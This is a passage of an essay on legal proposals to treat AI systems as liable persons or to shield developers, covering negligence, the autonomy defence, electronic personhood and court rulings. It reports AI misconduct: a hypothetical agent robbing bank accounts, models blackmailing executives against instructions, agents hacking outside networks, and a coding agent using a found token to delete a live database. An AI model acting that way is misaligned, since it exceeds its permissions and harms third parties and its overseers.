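# Treating AI models as independent actors to limit developers' liability: the proposals and the objections

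## What the proposals would change

When an AI system causes harm, courts look for a person or company to pay for it. The system itself cannot be sued or own anything to pay with, because it has the legal status of an object. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI is classed as an object everywhere the law has settled the question. When an object such as a faulty appliance or a dog does harm, responsibility normally falls on a person who made, sold or owned it.

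Several proposals would break that link. Some would make the AI system the responsible party, or give that role to a company that the system runs, so that the firms behind the system owe less or nothing. Others would leave the status of AI unchanged and grant immunity to its developer, the firm that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. As of December 2026, no such regime appears to be in force anywhere.

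### The 100 million dollar case

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A second firm, the deployer, runs the model as an agent, which plans and carries out a task over many steps with little human input. The deployer instructs the agent to make money. The agent breaks into the bank accounts of a manufacturer that has no contract with either firm, takes 100 million dollars and loses it in bad trades. Nobody at the developer or the deployer intended or predicted this. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) calls a similar scenario "autonomous misbehavior".

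Today the manufacturer would sue the developer, the deployer or both, and would not need a contract with either. In the 19th century, a person hurt by a product could generally sue only a seller they had dealt with. The American case of MacPherson v. Buick ended that rule in the early 20th century, according to a history of the subject on Lawfare. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, now imposes a duty of care towards everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk.

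It is less certain whether the suit would succeed. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, barristers and academics, published Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement on unintended harm caused by AI. According to the passage most relevant to the case, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a developer or deployer, or both, would be "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes when it acts autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

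The deployer is probably more exposed to liability than the developer. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce expects courts to hold careless users of AI liable for foreseeable harm. It thinks the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other firms build, will usually escape liability for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The developer's position therefore depends on how a court describes what happened. "An agent with access to the internet broke the law in pursuit of its goal" sounds foreseeable, but the same event described as "this agent robbed this manufacturer" does not.

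Each U.S. state has its own tort law, and courts have only recently begun to hear suits about foundation models. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose statements of the law influence judges, announced a project called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

The two firms' contract with each other may well say that the deployer bears any loss. Developers routinely use such terms to push liability onto smaller firms, according to *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, summarizes its own model bill. Such a clause determines which of the two firms ultimately bears the loss, but it does not bind the manufacturer, which did not sign the contract.

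Now suppose the agent were the only responsible party. The manufacturer would have to sue the agent and could collect no more than the agent owned. If the agent owned 2 million dollars, the manufacturer would bear the other 98 million itself. It therefore matters a good deal whether a proposal makes the AI liable as well as the firms or instead of them. Adding the AI as a defendant can only help the manufacturer, but if the AI replaces the firms and owns nothing, the manufacturer recovers nothing.

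### The legal terms

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts and appear in court under one's own name. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes it as a bundle of rights and obligations that can differ between kinds of person. Companies and humans, for example, are both legal persons but have different bundles. In the case, the developer, the deployer and the manufacturer are all legal persons, but the agent is not.

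Limited liability means that the owners of a company lose at most what they put in. If the deployer is a company with 5 million dollars, the manufacturer can take the 5 million but ordinarily cannot take the shareholders' own savings. Under present law, the manufacturer could therefore go largely unpaid if the deployer were small and the developer were not liable. The Law Commission notes that lawyers have called limited liability a "privilege". English companies obtain it by registering with the state, naming their directors and filing annual accounts.

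Negligence is carelessness that causes foreseeable harm to someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. The manufacturer would have to show, for instance, that the developer released the model without testing how it behaved when told to make money, or that the deployer gave it free access to the internet and did not monitor it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, but notes that the ordinary duty of care covers injury to people and their property, and that claims for purely financial loss are much more restricted. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty where a model causes economic injury by behaving in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, such as emptying a stranger's bank account. The claim would be easier to bring if the model had wrecked the manufacturer's machinery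 instead.

Product liability makes a maker or seller responsible for harm from a defective product. The manufacturer would have to establish that a model is a product and argue that one that steals is defective. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues reported that American courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. In England, A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains, the relevant statute generally applies only to AI inside a physical product, and only to death, personal injury or damage to private property, so it would not cover stolen money. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software, including AI, as a product. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) gives December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law.

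Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. If they added the release of powerful AI models to the list, the developer could owe the 100 million dollars even after taking every reasonable precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this conceivable, but point out that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. (Product liability often goes by the name of strict liability too, though in many American states it is a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules.)

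Vicarious liability is liability for somebody else's wrong, as when an employer pays for what an employee did at work. Whittaker reports the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. The deployer could still be vicariously liable for an employee who set the system up carelessly.

Perhaps none of these doctrines should cover all AI harm by itself. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for negligence in some settings and for product liability, strict liability or special legislation in others.

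### Four routes to the same result

A firm can try to defeat the manufacturer's claim by arguing in court that the AI acted on its own. This autonomy defence needs no new law. Either the developer or the deployer can raise it, and it protects whichever of them succeeds. In a negligence suit, the firm has to argue that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, or that the agent's conduct was an "intervening cause" that broke the causal link between the firm's carelessness and the loss. The defence does not make the agent liable in the firm's place, so if both firms succeed, nobody owes the manufacturer anything. The Law Commission calls this outcome a "liability gap".

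A developer will struggle to argue that no one could have foreseen an agent's misconduct, given results like those the Law Commission recounts. In one experiment, a leading developer gave 16 models access to email inside a fictitious company, and some of them blackmailed executives or leaked secrets against express instructions. English negligence law requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about.

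A legislature could fill the gap by making the AI system itself a legal person, usually called an electronic person, that is responsible for its own debts, without placing it inside a company. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most advanced robots. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, treats this as a warning. The maker of a self-driving car could say that the car should pay the damages, which is "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. The idea still has supporters, including Brensing (2026), whose *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* presents personhood as a "functional instrument" for harms that existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute to developers, operators or users.

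Electronic personhood could protect both the developer and the deployer, but how far would depend on the drafting. A statute that only let people sue the agent would leave the manufacturer free to sue the two firms for their own carelessness. It might even add to the deployer's exposure, because an agent with legal personhood would be a "somebody else" for whom the deployer, as its employer, could be vicariously liable. The firms would be shielded only if the statute made the agent's liability exclusive, or if courts read it that way. The Law Commission lists this separation from liability both as an argument for AI personhood, because it would encourage developers, and as an argument against, because AI systems could become "liability shields".

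The third possibility uses a company, which is already a legal person. Somebody sets up the company, puts the AI in charge and owns it with limited liability. When the agent takes the 100 million dollars, the company owes the debt and the owner loses only the money invested. The owner might be the deployer, an investor, or the developer if it keeps the company for itself. The owner's limited liability does not protect a developer that only sells the model to the company, and the manufacturer can still sue that developer for the developer's own negligence.

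How much new law this requires depends on how much of the management the AI formally takes over. A company with human directors can already use an AI agent for its daily business. It is less clear whether an AI can replace the directors. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary, suggests that it might already be possible to set up a corporation run by agents that are not persons, even in the four US states that have banned AI personhood. Nobody appears to have tested such an arrangement in court. Delaware's draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would remove the doubt by expressly providing for such a company.

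The last route is a safe harbour, a statute that gives developers immunity if they meet certain conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary tort suits and the "net" of funds that compensate victims regardless of fault. In Haykel's version, developers earn immunity through measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, also proposes a safe harbour. According to a US government report, NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), only a small minority of commenters discussed safe harbours, and some of them doubted that firms should have one for harm from their own systems.

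A safe harbour makes a developer immune if it met certain conditions before the accident, whether or not the AI acted independently. If the developer met them, the manufacturer's suit against it fails at the outset, but the manufacturer's claim against the deployer survives unless the statute covers deployers too. A state could therefore forbid courts to treat an AI as a person and still pass a law that exempts the developer from liability.

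### Personhood as a legal device

The word "personhood" can lead readers to confuse legal status with consciousness or moral worth. Chesterman separates two reasons for making something a legal person. The instrumental reason is convenience, as with companies, whose legal personhood simplifies ownership, contracts and lawsuits. The inherent reason is that the being matters in its own right, as a human does. Alexander and colleagues similarly distinguish "fictional" persons, such as companies, which the law creates and a legislature can abolish by repealing a statute, from natural persons, who exist anyway and whose status the law recognises.

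The liability proposals rely on the instrumental reason. A company can own property and pay fines without feeling anything, and an electronic person would not need an inner life either. AI Frontiers distinguishes between a limited status that imposes duties or liability, laws that protect an AI's welfare, and political rights such as the vote. A legislature could adopt any one of these without the others. For example, cruelty laws already protect dogs, although dogs are not legal persons and are not liable for the harm they cause.

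Legislators in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin recently proposed bills that would both declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from bearing responsibility for harm. The second provision does not depend on the first. Proof that a model could suffer might be a reason to treat it kindly, but it would not settle whether a manufacturer that lost $100 million should collect from the model or from the firms that built and ran it.

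## The defence that the AI acted on its own

To win a negligence suit in the $100 million case, the manufacturer must prove that a firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm breached that duty by being careless, that the carelessness in fact caused the loss, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind. A firm using the autonomy defence disputes the last two points by arguing that the agent chose to rob the manufacturer, and that this choice breaks the causal link between the firm's conduct and the loss.

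### How a chain of causation breaks

Courts usually test factual cause by asking whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The manufacturer must show that a missing precaution, such as a monitor on the agent's network traffic, would probably have stopped the theft. It is not enough to show that the theft would not have happened if the deployer had left the agent switched off. A developer accused of skipping some tests can reply that those tests would have found nothing, which is an ordinary answer to a negligence claim and not specific to AI.

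An intervening cause can defeat the claim even when the harm clearly would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a railway carelessly spills petrol in a street. The railway is normally liable for the fire if a passer-by accidentally drops a match. But if an arsonist lights the petrol, courts have traditionally not held the railway liable, because somebody who understood the situation freely chose to do harm. The victim can then sue the arsonist.

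A large exception is that a deliberate act does not break the chain of causation if the risk of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a security company that leaves a warehouse unlocked cannot escape liability by arguing that the burglar acted deliberately.

A machine's output usually does not break the chain of causation between a firm's conduct and the harm. When a dog bites or a brake fails, courts do not ask whether the dog or the brake made a free choice. Nonhuman events can break the chain, but generally only if they are extraordinary, like a flood that nobody could have planned for. A firm therefore gains little by proving that its AI agent "decided" to steal, because it has to show that the decision was unforeseeable. The agent's conduct is also hardly independent of the developer that trained it or the deployer that gave it its goal and internet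 access.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that tort law expects either a simple tool under a person's control or a person who can answer for their own acts, and that a modern AI system is neither. It gives the example of a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI launches subordinate agents, which copy huge amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user neither ordered the copying nor knew of it.

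The example is persuasive largely because it involves copyright law, where, Mukherjee and Chang explain, direct liability requires a volitional act of copying and contributory liability requires knowledge or wilful blindness. Negligence requires neither, so the manufacturer could win by proving carelessness, though it would lose if it had to prove that the deployer meant to steal. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how the system pursued its goal, what it predicted and what safeguards it had, and to use the answers as evidence about the humans behind it, without making the AI a legal person.

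A human's choice can still relieve the developer of liability, but no human chose the theft in this case. If an employee of the deployer had bypassed the model's safeguards and told the agent to rob the manufacturer, the developer would have a respectable argument that this deliberate act was an intervening cause. The argument would be harder to make if an outsider had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, because developers know that people try this.

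### What courts have decided

Most rulings so far concern statements that AI systems generated. The one most often cited as an example of the autonomy defence arose from a claim for 880 Canadian dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduced fare, but did not receive it.

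In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". This was his interpretation of an argument that the airline never explained, but others have since attributed the separate-entity description to Air Canada itself, among them the Office of Senate Floor Analyses in *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's legislators.

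Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers need not check one page of a site against another. The decision gives little support for any general rule, because Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, Air Canada offered no information about how the chatbot worked, and nobody argued about foreseeability.

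A Munich court gave a much fuller answer in May 2026. Two related publishing companies had found that a Google search for their name plus the German word for "scam" produced an AI overview, a machine-written summary above the search results. The summary began with "yes" and connected the companies with subscription traps and unrelated firms. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

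The court, LG München I (2026), held that the overview was Google's own statement. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Readers' ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever makes it, especially when the text reads as a complete answer without a warning. The judges also saw a gap in protection if Google were liable only for obvious violations after a complaint. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the statements, so they would have had no one to sue over less obvious falsehoods.

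*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) places the Munich ruling in a line of similar German decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the ruling with another recent German decision on AI output and thinks the two take different approaches. The Munich ruling is an interim injunction from a court of first instance. It awards no damages, and the rule behind it does not require fault, so the judges did not have to decide whether a careful company would have foreseen the error. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), compared a German case, then still on appeal, with a Canadian one. It suggested that the two may point to a trend in which courts effectively hold companies strictly liable for what the chatbots on their own websites say.

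A Chinese decision shows that a court can find for an AI company without treating its AI as a person or shifting the blame to it. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that an AI has no civil status and cannot make a binding promise, and that this promise did not express the company's will. It then applied a fault standard and found that the company had used the industry's usual techniques for accuracy and displayed clear warnings, and that Liang had shown no actual harm.

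In the United States the best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had ties to the company. The defendants argued that users have a free-speech right under the First Amendment to receive the chatbot's words, and that the app was a service to which product liability does not apply. They did not argue that the chatbot was responsible.

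In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical account on the blog of Eric Goldman, a specialist in internet law, quotes the main holdings. The judge was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, although the company could assert its users' right to receive it. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. On negligence, she found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app to the public.

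That last finding matters most for the autonomy defence because it attributes the risk to the release itself, without referring to what the company expected any particular conversation to contain. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker. Goldman reads this as suggesting that any firm supplying a model for someone else's product could be strictly liable for the results, which would expose the developer in the $100 million case to liability.

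The court never made a final ruling on any of this. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and Garcia never had to prove hers. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit and several others from Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court documents did not disclose (Associated Press, 2026). The Florida court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

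In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted an injunction that had kept Perplexity's AI shopping assistant off Amazon's site. Amazon had obtained the injunction by relying on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. "It is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", Judge Milan Smith wrote, in a passage quoted on Alex Goryachev's site. According to the site, the court regarded the assistant as a tool and not a person under the statute.

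The 9th Circuit sent the case back for further proceedings and, as Enterprise DNA (2026) notes, left open whether users might themselves be liable under the Act, so Vaughn goes too far in *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* by saying the ruling makes users liable for what agents do. The ruling still shows how a developer can benefit when a court treats an agent as a mere tool, because the act then belongs to whoever used the tool. But the assistant in that case was helping users do things on Amazon's site, whereas the deployer in the $100 million case never asked for a robbery and could fairly say the comparison fails.

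### Speech rights and blame

AI companies have often relied on free speech in these disputes, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they are not responsible for their systems' output. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) accuses them of treating the output as human speech when rights are at issue and as the machine's own doing when someone assigns blame, and he calls the result "agency without accountability".

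Schneier's evidence comes from court filings and public statements. Defending a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, OpenAI invoked the First Amendment. It also argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had circumvented its safeguards. Elon Musk's xAI told a Colorado court that every choice in building its chatbot Grok is an expressive act. When Grok had praised Hitler the previous summer, the company blamed a code update independent of the model. For two decades, Google told American courts that its search results are its own opinion, but in a Minnesota defamation suit over an AI overview, it said that the system merely summarised the web.

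On Schneier's own account of the filings, the companies have a reasonable answer to the charge of contradiction. Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive words, which does not depend on the company being the speaker. Goldman observes that this let the defendants avoid saying whether they publish the chatbot's output, which leaves them free to take either position in other suits, such as defamation. OpenAI's pleas are also compatible. A newspaper can claim the protection of free speech and also deny that it was careless, and American courts let defendants plead alternative defences. Google's two positions are harder to reconcile, though they concern different products. xAI's blaming of a code update is a poor example of blaming the machine, because the company itself made the update.

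Schneier's better argument is that the First Amendment protects expressive choice, and nobody at the company wrote, read or chose the chatbot's sentences before they reached the user. He concludes that such text is a product, and that its maker should be responsible for it. The Munich court reasoned similarly. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person had formed it as a conviction, which made offering the overview mainly a business activity.

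Critics of the *Garcia* ruling reply that strings of words are plainly speech, whoever the speaker is. Goldman takes this view, and a commentary published by AEI, an American think tank, warns that ruling otherwise would deter the development of generative AI. If the critics are right, a company could defeat some claims over chatbot output without mentioning autonomy. The argument would not help the firms in the $100 million case, because breaking into a bank account is not expression.

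### California's ban on the defence

California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026, when Assembly Bill 316 took effect. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments. The section would apply to both firms in the 100 million dollar case, and to a firm between them that had modified the model.

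The legislature acted before the problem arose. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and its one example of an attempt was Air Canada. The stated purpose was to preserve the incentive to take care. In *AI and Liability* (2026), Schneier writes that without that incentive, businesses could replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI, partly to avoid responsibility for mistakes they would have to answer for if an employee made them.

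Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They said they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. An amendment in September 2025 addressed this objection by letting defendants keep every other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and show the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility among everyone who was careless. The developer and the deployer can therefore blame each other, but presumably neither can assign a share of the fault to the AI agent, which is not a person.

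The Senate Judiciary Committee noted in *AB 316* (2025) that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower than it looks, since a lawyer who cannot argue that the agent acted by itself can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what it did. The hard cases will be those in which a defendant calls the agent's conduct an intervening cause. The section allows evidence about causation, but this argument is very close to the assertion it forbids, and the section does not define the boundary between them. The ban does not apply if the supposed intervening cause is a human, such as an employee who misused the agent.

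### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

The defence is most persuasive when an AI does something that no careful developer could have predicted. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that the maker or operator of a machine that learns is in principle unable to predict its future behaviour. If that is true, a court that rules against the maker punishes it for something it could not have prevented, and other makers learn nothing useful about what to do differently.

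The usual reply is that the product is known to be unpredictable. A person who keeps a tiger can foresee that it might maul someone, even without knowing whom or when. Likewise, a company that sells a system for finding its own means to a goal knows that some of those means will be unwelcome.

Past incidents have also made particular kinds of misconduct easier to foresee. Schneier recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model in a poorly controlled experiment hacked the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed numerous cases of agents breaking into outside networks to pursue their assigned goals. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that ran into a credentials problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume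 that held the company's live database. Brinsa objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word leaves out how the system got the power to do the damage. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of weak safeguards.

The reply goes too far if it treats every harm as foreseeable because an AI "might do anything". Negligence would then become strict liability. Courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A firm that, in late 2026, gave an agent open access to the internet and told it to make money would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable. But suppose a translation model produced an ordinary-looking sentence that wrecked the manufacturer's machine tools by triggering an unknown fault in their software. The developer should win that case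 because nobody could have expected this kind of damage, and a human translator who typed the same sentence would win for the same reason.

Even if the theft was foreseeable, the firm can still argue that it took reasonable care. American courts sometimes test this with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose each deployment of the agent carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 million theft, an expected loss of $10,000. A monitor costing $2,000 would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss to $1,000. That $9,000 reduction is more than the monitor costs, so a firm that omits it is careless under the formula.

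Suppose the firm installs the monitor, and it can remove the remaining risk only by giving up a deployment worth $50,000. Under Hand's formula, the firm may go ahead. If the theft happens, the manufacturer bears the whole $100 million loss, even though the theft was foreseeable. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. A ban like California's does not help this manufacturer, because the firm does not need to claim that the agent acted on its own. The manufacturer loses because it cannot prove that the firm was careless, and it would need a form of liability that does not require such proof.

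## Making the AI system itself the liable person

To make the agent in the $100 million case an electronic person, a legislature would have to give it a legal identity, provide it with assets, set the standard by which courts judge its conduct, and decide whether anyone else remains liable. The last decision matters most to the developer and the deployer, and a statute could easily leave it unresolved.

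### From registration to payment

A claimant must first identify the agent. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution that made electronic persons a political issue, suggested an EU register of advanced robots. Anyone could use a robot's individual number to look up its compensation fund, who had paid into the fund, and the fund's limit for property damage. If the manufacturer knew which agent had robbed it, it could use such a register to find out whether the agent was worth suing. But the agent in this case would not have qualified, because it is only software and Parliament listed "at least a minor physical support" among the characteristics of a smart robot.

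Someone must also speak for the agent in court. Alexander and colleagues describe how New Zealand, when it gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River in 2017, set up two governing bodies of Māori and government representatives to represent the river. An agent could have a similar guardian, but a guardian picked by the deployer would have a strong reason to let the agent take all the blame.

The agent's money could come from capital, earnings or insurance. In *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, Lima and Cha (2020) think that society might one day hold AI systems responsible alongside firms, but accept that the systems would need assets or insurance to compensate anyone. Capital is a deposit that a firm makes before the agent starts work. According to Chesterman, Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo found a model for this in the Roman *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could trade despite not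 being a legal person. Chesterman grants that legislators could create something similar today, but considers a long-abandoned law of slavery a poor argument for doing so.

An agent could earn money for compensation by keeping part of what its customers pay, but it would have little for anyone it harms in its first week. Insurance avoids that problem, but liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured causes on purpose, and insurers would have to decide whether an agent that empties a bank account does so on purpose.

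The court would then need a standard of liability. Under negligence, it would have to ask what a careful AI would have done, a question that is easy to answer for a bank robbery but hard for a missed diagnosis. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would only have to prove that the agent took the money. After judgment, the insurer would pay up to the policy limit, and whoever held the agent's account would hand over the money in it. If these payments did not cover the judgment, the legislature would need a rule on whether a bankrupt agent may keep running and pay the rest from future earnings.

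### Why the firms would still be liable

None of these steps removes the manufacturer's claims against the two firms. Alexander and colleagues argue that making some AI systems legal persons would add remedies without shielding manufacturers, just as employers can be liable for their employees and parents for their children.

Workers' compensation in the United States shows how exclusive liability, the further rule that would free the firms, can work. Injured workers collect a set benefit without proving that anyone was careless, and in return they generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. This bargain is tolerable because money is available to pay the benefits. An exclusive claim against an AI system would similarly prevent injured people from suing the firms, but money to compensate them would be available only if the statute secured it.

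Parliament's resolution listed electronic personhood for robots (paragraph 59(f)) and protection for firms (paragraph 59(c)) as separate options. Under 59(c), which did not depend on personhood, a robot's manufacturer, programmer, owner or user would have had limited liability if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly bought insurance. Elsewhere Parliament insisted that the law should not reduce damages merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except in cases of property damage. A business might therefore have faced a cap on its claim for lost property, even though a person injured by a robot would have kept a full claim.

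Personhood could still weaken claims against the developer even if no rule made the AI system solely liable. The developer's lawyers would surely compare an agent that is a legal person to the arsonist who lit the railway's spilled petrol, and argue that its independent act broke the chain of causation.

Comparative fault could cost the manufacturer more. In many American states, a careless defendant pays only its own percentage of the loss. If a jury put 80 percent of the fault on the agent, 15 percent on the deployer and 5 percent on the developer, the two firms would together owe $20 million of the $100 million loss. The manufacturer would have to seek the other $80 million from the agent. Today the two firms would presumably have to share the whole loss. A legislature that wanted personhood to help victims could prevent both results by adding a sentence that keeps the firms liable for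 the agent's share.

### From Solum to the European Parliament

Legal scholars considered personhood for AI long before any AI could have used it. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI could not compensate the beneficiaries if it broke its duties. Solum replied that it could carry insurance, which is still the standard answer to this objection.

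The idea of making an AI system itself liable reached the European Parliament in a 2016 draft motion. Fortune (2016) reported that VDMA, a German industry association whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, considered the proposals too complicated and too early. Parliament still adopted its resolution in February 2017. It reasoned that existing rules cover harm traceable to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but would not be enough for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably.

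Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study six options, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The last was to create, "in the long run", a status for at least the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament wrote that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also thought that a trainer's responsibility should grow with the length of the robot's training.

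In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personhood, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). By April, more than 150 experts had signed it. Euronews (2018) quoted the letter's description of the status that month as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". Alexander and colleagues put the number of signatories at 285.

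The signatories thought that science fiction had distorted Parliament's view of robots. In passages that Gizmodo quotes, they also compared the new status with existing legal models. A robot with the legal status of a human could claim pay or citizenship, which in their view would contradict European human rights law. A robot with the status of a company would lack the people who represent and direct a company.

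The human rights argument does not apply to Parliament's proposal, since paragraph 59(f) concerned payment for damage and gave robots no right to wages or a passport. The argument about companies is better, because a legislature could appoint a guardian to represent the robot and sign court papers, but the guardian would not control the robot as directors control a company.

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies also rejected the idea in 2019. It concluded that legal personality was unnecessary because the harm "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies" (quoted in CR-online, 2019). According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the group added that legal personality would require someone to assign funds to the systems.

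The group illustrated this with a self-driving car. If the car owned enough to pay victims what they would receive under today's insurance, making it a legal person would be a formality. If it owned less, victims would try to collect from whoever benefited from the car. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment of the group's report, objects to this "radical exclusion of electronic personhood". The car example leaves out one possible benefit. Victims might find a single defendant easier to sue, even if the sum stays the same.

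Parliament changed its position in October 2020. In a new resolution on civil liability for AI, it stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. Its draft regulation would have barred those operators from avoiding liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. California has since adopted a similar rule.

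The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. It proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) attributes the withdrawal to limited agreement among member states and resistance from companies. Baeyaert also stresses that a legislature can decide who pays for AI harm without deciding whether AI is a person.

### The argument from the responsibility gap

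Many arguments for electronic persons start from the "responsibility gap", which Alexander and colleagues define as a mismatch between how people attribute responsibility for AI harm and how they think they ought to. Lima and Cha make the idea more precise by separating blame from liability. On the account they use, blame requires a moral agent who acted freely, caused the harm, knew enough and did wrong. A developer may not have known what a self-learning system would do, and the system is not a moral agent, so there can be nobody to blame for the harm.

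Even when no one is to blame for a harm, legislatures could make developers or deployers pay for it through strict liability. The argument from a gap in blame therefore supports electronic personhood only if one also assumes that a firm that took every reasonable precaution should not have to pay. Anyone who assumes this still has to explain why the victim, who also did nothing wrong, should collect only what the AI system owns.

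In the case of the translation model that wrecked the machine tools though no one was careless, an electronic person under strict liability would pay something, but so would a compulsory insurance policy in the deployer's name. Alexander and colleagues similarly think that existing tort law, with some new rules, may be adequate for the AI systems of 2025, and that making those systems persons would not obviously close the gap.

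### Other arguments for an AI defendant

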